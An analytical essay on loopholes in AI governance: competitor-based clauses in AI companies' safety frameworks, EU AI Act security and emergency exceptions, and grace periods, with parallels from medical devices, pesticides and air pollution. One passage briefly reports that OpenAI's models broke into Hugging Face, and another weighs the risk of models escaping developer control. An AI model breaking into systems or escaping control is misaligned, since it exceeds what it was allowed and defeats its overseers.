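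| Who is told? | The public, in a risk report | The public | The clause names nobody | The clause names nobody |

If two companies' models could each help someone carry out the same attack, a literal reading of Meta's test would count neither model as critical, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but its framework also has a second way to take competitors into account. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. This part of the framework does not require rigorous confirmation, a public announcement or safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards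 because of a rival without invoking the clause that sets those conditions.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely situation. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution.

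The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI's clause leaves its safeguards unchanged if the company can't establish what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply in that case. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to know. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company.

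### How the clauses spread

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, considered loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The company broadened this exception in October 2024. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add only a "small" amount of risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and argue for regulation to the US government.

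Google DeepMind's first framework had no such clause. Its second, in February 2025, made adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the clause about security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included comparisons to other models or tools in their first frameworks, published in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released one. All six companies had adopted or broadened these clauses within about six months.

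Until 2026, Anthropic still described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer show the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.
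- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

The policy says that if one developer paused while others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

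Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. The old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals had weaker ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, such as the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised regular risk reports and a "significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

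Williams and Freund first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. On balance they came to prefer it, because keeping the promise and then using the old escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the risk reports.

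Critics were harsher. The old escape clause was in a footnote, and many people had understood the promise to pause as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that the new policy has no test a model must pass before release. He is right that Anthropic gave up something of value, even if the old promise was always conditional. A company that breaks a public promise to pause has to explain itself, but Anthropic can now publish a report admitting high risk and go ahead without breaking its policy.

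The change has a limited effect on Anthropic's legal duties, because the company addresses the state laws' safety framework requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not violate those laws by itself.

### The European allowance for security

The European Union's Code of Practice has a narrower exemption. Signatories must protect a model with systemic risk against theft unless it is less capable than an open-weight model. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

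Anyone can also test the open model, so the company doesn't have to guess what the model can do. Google DeepMind's clause reaches further, because "publicly available" could include a closed model that customers can use but not download. If a rival secures its weights poorly, they are more likely to be stolen, but until they are, a thief still gains something by stealing Google DeepMind's. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether the European rules also let a company compare itself with competitors when it chooses safeguards against misuse or accidents.

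### Testing the argument

The case for lowering safeguards in response to a competitor has three premises:

1. The rival's model is at least as capable in the relevant area.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Matching the rival would add little to the total risk.

Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a rival's closed model. Published scores may come from different tests or overstate the model's abilities, and OpenAI's clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which may have no published scores. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps but requires the rival's cooperation. A company that overestimates a rival's model will lower its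 own safeguards without good reason.

The rival's safeguards are often harder to judge than its model. Companies keep some of them secret, and testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal, for example, a team that reviews suspicious accounts afterwards. Two companies can also get equally good results with different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's, and that competitive pressure may lead them to underrate a rival's. Open-weight models are easier to judge because users can remove their safeguards.

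Even if both comparisons are correct, matching the rival may still add risk. According to Williams and colleagues, it adds no misuse risk only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. A would-be attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the skill to run an open model. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can combine two models to do harm that neither would enable alone, for instance by giving the difficult but innocent-looking steps to a capable model and the rest to a weaker one that doesn't refuse.

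The argument is weakest for models that might escape their developers' control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second, independent model with the same risk raises the total to almost 2%. If the models could cooperate or copy each other's methods, the total might be higher. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement. The clause would be easier to defend if it applied only to misuse, and only when the rival's model is open or the rival has agreed to a test.

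### How small changes add up

A second company can add harm by weakening its safeguards to match a competitor's, and accidents are the simplest example. Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million each year, and that strong safeguards cut this to one in ten million. Firm A has 100 million users and weak safeguards, so it harms 100 people a year. Firm B has 200 million users and strong safeguards, so it harms 20. If Firm B weakens its safeguards to match Firm A's, it harms 200 people, and the total rises from 120 to 300. The total rises because far more people are using a chatbot with weak safeguards, even though Firm B's chatbot is no more dangerous to each user than Firm A's.

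Firm B might reply that its customers dislike strict safeguards and will leave for Firm A anyway. If half of them did, the total without relaxation would be 210 (200 at Firm A and 10 at Firm B), which is worse than 120 but much better than 300.

Risk can also compound when each company compares its model with the riskiest one on the market. Suppose every company regards a 10% increase over that level as small. If the riskiest level starts at 100, the first company may move to 110 and the next to 121. After ten such increases, the level is about 259 (100 × 1.1^10). Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and note that it could go unnoticed if nobody monitors the total.

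OpenAI's clause prevents this particular result because it requires safeguards more protective than the rival's. If every company followed it and their models were equally capable, none could exceed the risk level of the riskiest company, but the others could still move towards it. For example, if one careless company has a risk level of 100 and four careful ones are at 20, the average is 36. The four could relax to 99 and remain more protective than the fifth, which would raise the average to just over 99. If the careless company then rose to 150, the others could relax their safeguards again.

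OpenAI's separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should prevent such a slide. Its effect depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningfully", which the framework doesn't define, and on whether each company considers what the others are likely to do next. The requirement to be more protective also concerns safeguards rather than risk, so a model with slightly better safeguards than its rival could still be more dangerous if it is much more capable.

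Courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who became ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure there, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. A developer that had recognised a risk, introduced a safeguard and then removed it would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

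### The danger of falling behind

The best argument for these clauses is that a careful company might make the world less safe by holding back alone. If it stopped for a year, less careful developers could take the lead, win its customers and hire its researchers. The careful company would have less money for safety research and less influence over standards and laws. The less careful developers would build their models anyway, and the careful company would no longer be at the frontier to study the dangers or warn about them.

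This could be true, but it justifies less than the clauses allow. The argument applies to safeguards that would be very expensive or cause long delays, and many would not. Anthropic itself wrote that it had introduced its current protections against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost. A company wouldn't lose the lead by keeping filters it already runs. Any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can also make this argument, and most companies probably think so. If they all rely on it, none of them will slow down, even if they would all prefer to.

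OpenAI slowed down on its own in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. As of 18 August, it was also holding back its largest planned training run. In its announcement, OpenAI did not make either step depend on what competitors did. This shows that a leading company can pause alone, but two weeks is too short to show much about what a company would lose in a long pause.

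If competition keeps any one company from acting alone, the natural remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. OpenAI has called for collective action among the leading companies and for government measures to change their incentives. Until such a rule exists, a company that relaxes its safeguards because of competitors could at least state what would lead it to restore them. OpenAI's clause has no stated end, so if the rival fixed its model a month later, the clause would not require OpenAI to return to its earlier standard.

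### Weakened pledges across the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous capability levels. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected through 3 June, and the reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse its February change and that Google DeepMind undo its "backsliding".

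The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, so it was unlikely to welcome these changes. Despite the weakened pledge, its reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, ahead of OpenAI with a C+, Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a C-. Mistral and DeepSeek, which had published no framework, failed. Comparing companies only by how much they have weakened their promises would favor those that never made any.

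The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing. All three attached the condition that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. Nobody had specified what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

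### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American regulation of medical devices has relied on comparisons with existing products since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the federal drug and device law, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device without proving from scratch that they are safe and effective. It must instead show the FDA that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, be as safe and effective, and have no technological differences that raise new kinds of safety question.

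The first predicates were devices sold before the 1976 law, most of which the FDA had never assessed for safety. Any new device the agency cleared could then become a predicate. A product could therefore be very similar to its own predicate but quite different from the first device in the chain, without anyone having tested the whole change in patients.

The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, reached American patients this way in 2005, without a clinical trial. Its metal parts rubbed together and shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. British data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. In *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced its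 ancestry through a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips of a type that surgeons had largely abandoned in the 1970s.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, reviewing the pathway at the FDA's request, concluded that 510(k) clearance could not serve as a test of safety and effectiveness while the law required only equivalence. It did not claim that devices cleared this way were generally dangerous, but it recommended that the FDA replace the process rather than try to repair it.

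The FDA kept the pathway, and there are good arguments for it. Most 510(k) devices pose moderate risks, and many are small improvements on products that doctors have used for years. Requiring a full clinical trial for each new version of a catheter or an infusion pump would delay improvements and might drive small manufacturers out of the market. Defenders pointed out that well under 1% of cleared devices faced the most serious type of recall. Critics replied that 510(k) devices accounted for 71% of such recalls between 2005 and 2009. Both figures can be right, because the FDA clears far more devices through this pathway than it approves after a full review.

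The device comparison is in some ways stricter than the one in AI frameworks. A manufacturer has to show that its product is as safe as the predicate, and a government agency checks the claim. An AI company judges its own claim about a rival that may be keeping the relevant facts secret. The FDA can also stop accepting comparisons for a type of device that proves too dangerous. In 2016 it required full approval for metal-on-metal hips, while continuing to clear ordinary devices by comparison. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only to models that have reached the High or Critical level, where a mistake would do the most harm.

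## National security, emergencies and government use

AI laws also contain exceptions for governments. A law can permanently exempt a whole field, such as military AI. It can exempt a particular user, such as the federal government, in every field. Or it can let someone skip a required step in an emergency and make up for it afterwards. Officials defend all three on security grounds, but only the emergency exception has a natural point at which it should stop, when the emergency ends.

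### Military and intelligence AI in Europe

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence agencies. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), no one has to get approval for the use or report it.

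According to the Act's preamble, in the version published by the Council of the EU, the EU treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Some states regulate their own agencies. Constantino and van der Linden note that Dutch law already requires the country's intelligence service to check the quality of its data and use trustworthy algorithms, so the AI Act might add little there. They still think the Act should have set common rules, because other states have questionable records.

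The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. According to the preamble, the Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system that police borrow, even temporarily, and the police must then make sure it complies. But an ordinary commercial program is exempt while an army uses it only for defence, so the European Commission's description of exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes is narrower than the law.

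Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that regulators who first see a military system when it is borrowed for civilian use can't fully examine how its developers collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already face procurement and certification standards. Meeting those standards may show that a system works on a battlefield, but it is weak evidence that the system treats travellers at an airport fairly.

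### Does the exclusion contradict earlier case law?

In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that EU law forbids national laws that make telecoms companies indiscriminately keep or hand over data about people's communications, even to protect national security (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). The court rejected governments' argument that national security put these laws outside EU law altogether, holding that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

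*National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that, under the court's rulings, whether EU law applies depends on who does the work. EU law covers what telecoms companies do for intelligence services, but not what the services do alone. Article 2(3) of the AI Act makes no such distinction. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) argues that the article therefore conflicts with the court's case law, which ranks above the Act.

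However, the court was interpreting a privacy directive that already regulated telecoms companies. It held that governments could not avoid that directive by citing national security. This does not mean that every EU law must cover security work. Constantino and van der Linden draw a more modest conclusion from the ruling, that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. This seems right, and it means that legislators chose the exclusion and could narrow it.

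A more practical problem is deciding what counts as national security. The Act covers police work to protect public security, but terrorism can threaten both public and national security. The court says a threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, whereas risks to public security are general and permanent. A developer can't apply that test when it puts a product on sale. Governments can also define national security too broadly, and Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that EU governments already invoke it to avoid scrutiny of AI surveillance.

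Other laws still set some limits. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data protection law applies, for example, when an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider collected. Human rights treaties also continue to bind the member states.

### A model with both military and civilian users

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model throughout Europe, and a defence ministry builds it into a system that picks out targets in drone footage. The company still has duties under the Act because the model is on the market, but the ministry's targeting system is exempt. If border police later use that system to watch a crossing, the Act applies to it, and the police must make it comply, perhaps without access to the data used to develop it.

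The law is less clear if the company trains a separate model for the ministry alone. Article 2(3)'s exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while the Act's research exclusions also mention "AI models". On a literal reading, the duties for general-purpose models could therefore apply to a purely military one. The ministry could argue, probably more persuasively, that Article 2(3) also protects each state's powers over national security, and that a duty to give documents to the European AI Office might affect those powers.

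Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build separate products just to use the exclusion. This argument was more persuasive in 2024, because European governments are now spending much more on defence. Besliu describes EU-funded projects, including an €18 million effort to develop military AI, and reports that no EU institution has authority to track such systems once a project ends.

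Where the law does not apply, a supplier's own terms may be the main limit on military use. Besliu reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was resisting Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier that insists on such limits can therefore lose much more than the contract in dispute.

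### The American federal government

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers a source of harm and does not exempt any developer. A developer's safety framework would not have to address the risk of the Air Force lawfully using its model to plan a strike that killed 60 people, but it would still have to address the risk of terrorists using the same model. California has little power to regulate federal operations, so the exclusion mostly avoids a constitutional dispute. But a developer can't easily tell whether a classified use is lawful, and the statute doesn't explain how to find out.

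The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

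An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after a written risk assessment, if the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must track its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

A veterans' hospital might use the safety ground if a month of extra testing would delay a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. The ground about agency operations is looser, because the agency decides both how critical its work is and how much delay it can accept. The published summary at least lets outsiders see how often it makes those judgments.

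### Using AI before it has been approved

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46 allows a national regulator to authorise the use of a particular system while that assessment is still under way, but only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system and request authorisation afterwards.

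Article 5 has a separate procedure for live facial recognition. It bans police from scanning faces in public places in real time, except where this is strictly necessary to:

- find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
- locate a suspect in certain serious crimes punishable by at least four years in prison.

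These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. Police may look only for specific people and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights.

| | High-risk AI before assessment (Article 46) | Live facial recognition (Article 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it? | The national market surveillance authority | A court, or an independent authority whose decision is binding |
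| Who can start without approval if it is urgent? | Police and civil protection authorities | Police |
| When must they ask? | During or after use, "without undue delay" | Within 24 hours |
| When must they get an answer? | The Act sets no deadline | The Act sets no deadline |
| What happens if the answer is no? | They stop at once and discard the results | They stop at once and delete the data and results |
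| Who else finds out? | The European Commission and other member states | The market surveillance and data protection authorities |

If a child is abducted and police start scanning faces at a railway station at 6 p.m. on a Saturday, they must ask a judge for approval by 6 p.m. on Sunday and explain why they couldn't ask earlier. The preamble limits this to cases where getting approval first was "effectively and objectively impossible", so having a busy duty officer is not enough. If the judge refuses on Tuesday, the police must stop and delete what they collected. But they will have scanned passengers for three days, and deletion can't undo a wrongful stop. The 24-hour limit applies to the request, not the decision, so a country that wants a quick ruling has to require one in its own law.

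Article 46 waives only a procedure, and the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have an authorisation withdrawn. The main weakness is that an authorisation lasts for a "limited period" with no maximum. Regulators have had little reason to use the article so far, because the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

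In *Automating Authority*, Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, objects that the Act uses claims of urgency to justify weaker safeguards. It doubts that any AI system is effective enough to justify bypassing normal procedures. Statewatch also obtained a document in which an informal group of European police officers took credit for "important changes" to governments' negotiating position, including on remote biometrics. This lobbying is a reason to look closely at how police use the exceptions, though it doesn't show that the exceptions are wrong. The Commission must publish yearly figures on live facial recognition, without sensitive operational details.

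### Emergency clauses in company policies

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, had an emergency clause. If a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions. It promised to consult governments first and to make its case in public as far as possible. The conditions were very strict, but the clause gave nobody outside the company a veto and did not require Anthropic to restore the restrictions afterwards.

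In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its emergency clause with the broader clause about competitors, and its current policy gives the company enough discretion that it has less need for an emergency power. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 framework keeps safeguards in place during an emergency and lets staff ask the internal safety group for a faster review if a severe risk develops quickly.

### The case for emergency powers

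Following a rule can cause deaths, as waiting for permission to use COVID tests probably did in early 2020. A rescue service might face a similar delay after an earthquake if its best software for finding survivors were still two weeks from approval.

An emergency exception also keeps officials within the law. Without one, a police chief looking for an abducted child might use facial recognition anyway and hide it, or legislators might weaken the whole ban to allow for rare emergencies. With a legal route, the police at least file a request that a judge can refuse. These arguments are strong when the danger is sudden and the exception is brief. Two environmental laws show what can happen when neither is true.

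### Banned pesticides in Europe

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that harm bees. In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three of them. But Article 53 of its pesticide law lets a member state authorise a product for "limited and controlled use" for up to 120 days against a danger that the state can't contain by any other reasonable means. The state must inform the Commission and other member states but doesn't need their consent.

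Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. Some countries granted them for the same crops year after year, as Romania did for maize and sunflowers. Farmers mostly used the chemicals as seed coatings and sowed the seeds before anyone knew whether the pests would arrive.

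In 2020 a virus spread by aphids destroyed more than a quarter of France's sugar beet crop. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 authorisations for sugar beet from 2020 and 2021 and found all of them justified, because the alternatives were missing or inadequate. Its earlier review of authorisations from 2017 had found some unjustified. In 2020 the Commission barred Romania and Lithuania from repeating certain authorisations, about three years after the two countries had granted them.

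Pesticide Action Network Europe, another environmental group and a beekeeper challenged six Belgian authorisations. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour in case C-162/21. It held that a state can't use Article 53 to allow treated seeds that an EU regulation has expressly banned. The ruling didn't depend on how serious the emergency was. Within days, France dropped its plan to allow treated sugar beet seed for another year. States can still use Article 53 for unapproved pesticides that no such ban covers.

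### Air pollution exemptions in the United States

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years, and renew the exemption. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit "is not available" and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. Congress wrote this provision in 1990, and no president used it for 35 years.

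In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency set up an email address where companies could request exemptions from any of nine rules, and gave them until the end of the month to explain how they met the two conditions. On 8 April President Trump exempted nearly 70 coal-fired power plants from limits adopted in 2024. He added chemical plants, factories that sterilise medical equipment and iron ore processors in July, and copper smelters and coke ovens later in the year. In total the exemptions covered more than 150 plants.

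The proclamations state that the technology is not commercially viable and that the country needs reliable electricity, chemicals and medical supplies. The claim about technology is hard to reconcile with the EPA's 2024 finding that most coal plants already met the new limit on soot. Environmental and community groups sued over the coal plant exemptions in June 2025, and later over those for other industries. These suits are harder to bring than challenges to an agency's decision, because the main statute for challenging federal agencies in court doesn't cover the president. The EPA also proposed in June 2025 to repeal the 2024 limits for coal plants, so a plant's two-year exemption could last until the limits are repealed.

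### Why emergency use became routine

Strict wording didn't keep either exception rare. The Clean Air Act's conditions for an exemption hadn't changed since the decades when nobody used it, but in 2025 the president opposed the rules and the government invited whole industries to apply by email. The European ministries that approved pesticides had to answer to local farmers, while much of the benefit of protecting bees went to other people.

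The dangers were also predictable, since aphids return every spring and power companies knew the compliance date years ahead. An exception for a problem that recurs every year works as a standing exemption, however short each authorisation is. Expiry dates did little to prevent this in Europe, because states could grant a new authorisation the next season.

The AI Act's rules on live facial recognition avoid most of these problems. A judge has no stake in the investigation, each use needs its own approval, and police lose the results if they start early and approval is then refused. Article 46 is more vulnerable to them. A regulator may face pressure to help a local company or ministry, and "key industrial and infrastructural assets" could cover a power grid's ordinary needs. If assessments are always slow, every new system for the grid could seem urgent. A regulator could guard against this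 by asking why the applicant didn't start the assessment sooner, just as the preamble requires police to explain why they didn't ask a judge before scanning faces.

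## Grace periods, postponements and rules that spare existing products

New rules on AI rarely apply to every product on the same day. A grace period ends on a date written into the rule. A postponement moves that date, and a later decision can move it again. Grandfathering exempts an existing product until it changes, which may never happen. The EU AI Act uses all three, and they interact, so a 16-month postponement can exempt some products permanently.

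### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act's duties were originally due to begin in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. On 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun, the European Union published the omnibus, which postponed them. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Original start | Start now | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
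| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The same | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | The same | Had until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 | No exception |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
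| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged, while other existing high-risk systems have no deadline.

The exemption for existing high-risk systems also covers copies sold later. Under the omnibus's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same type and model without any new duties, provided the design stays the same. Credit-scoring software first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2040 without ever meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

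The Act ties the cut-off for this exemption to the date on which the high-risk duties begin, so postponing the duties also moved the cut-off. Software that ranks job applicants and first goes on sale in October 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but can now stay outside the rules indefinitely.

The Act's original preamble equates a "significant" change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the provider planned for the change in its first conformity assessment, but older systems never had one. Providers will therefore have to judge for themselves whether, for example, retraining a hiring tool on new data brings it under the Act.

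The omnibus also took machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the Act's main rules for high-risk AI. The Commission must add comparable requirements to the EU's separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This is a transfer rather than a lasting exemption if the Commission finishes on time. If it doesn't, only the general machinery rules will cover these systems.

Developers of new general-purpose models had a different kind of grace period. Their duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith during that year, even if they hadn't yet carried out all of its commitments.

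### A model released just before the cut-off

Suppose a developer puts a general-purpose model on the European market on 25 July 2025, a week before the cut-off. The developer used 3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. It then improves the model every month with another 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. By July 2027 it has released 24 updates and used 4.8 × 10^25 operations on them, more than it used for the original model. The updated model may be far more capable than the 2025 version.

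A developer that modifies its own older general-purpose AI model probably still has until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the grace period covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run and includes anything the developer later does to the model. A new large pre-training run would produce a new model, which would have to comply from its release.

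Other companies that modify the model face a stricter threshold of one third of the original computation, or 10^25 operations in this example. The developer's own updates pass that threshold in the sixth month with no legal effect. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) notes that earlier working documents also applied the one-third test to the original developer. The law firm considers the final position a good argument for developers rather than a settled rule, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

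The Commission's reading is easy to apply and avoids treating every small fix as a new model. But it ties the grace period to pre-training, though much of the progress now comes from later stages. A rival that released a similar model on 5 August 2025 had to meet the duties immediately, two years before the developer in the example. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether "version 5" of a model comes from a new pre-training run, since companies name their models as they like.

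Some of the relief continues after August 2027. Under the guidelines, developers don't have to retrain older models when they can't undo what they did, when some information about the training data no longer exists, or when retrieving it would be disproportionately difficult. They must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training data.

### South Korea, Colorado and New York

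South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on time, on 22 January 2026. However, the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and national damage.

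IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so the pause on investigations probably matters more. Without investigations, the ministry will learn little about which companies are ignoring the law.

But putting the law into effect showed where companies needed help. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that 212 of the 461 questions sent to the ministry's online help desk by late September concerned the duty to be transparent about AI, including how to label its output. Companies were also unsure which systems counted as "high-impact". The ministry is revising its guidance on which systems qualify and hopes to publish it in January 2027, or by June at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI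 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the guidance takes until June and the pause on fines lasts only the minimum year, fines could begin before the guidance is ready, which gives companies a good argument for extending the pause.

Colorado postponed its AI law twice and never applied the original version. In May 2024 the state passed the first broad American state law against discrimination by high-risk AI, due to start on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on how, so in August 2025 they moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that begins on 1 January 2027.

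New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine months after Governor Hochul signed the final version. This delay harms the public less than Colorado's because most developers the act covers have had nearly the same duties in California since January 2026. New York also needs the time to set up the office that will receive their reports.

| | What is delayed? | What ends the delay? | What applies in the meantime? |
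|---|---|---|---|
| EU, older general-purpose models | All the duties for these models | A fixed date | Other laws, such as copyright |
| EU, high-risk systems | Most duties | A fixed date, already moved once | The Act's bans and other laws |
| South Korea | Most investigations and all but exceptional fines | A decision by the ministry | The duties themselves |
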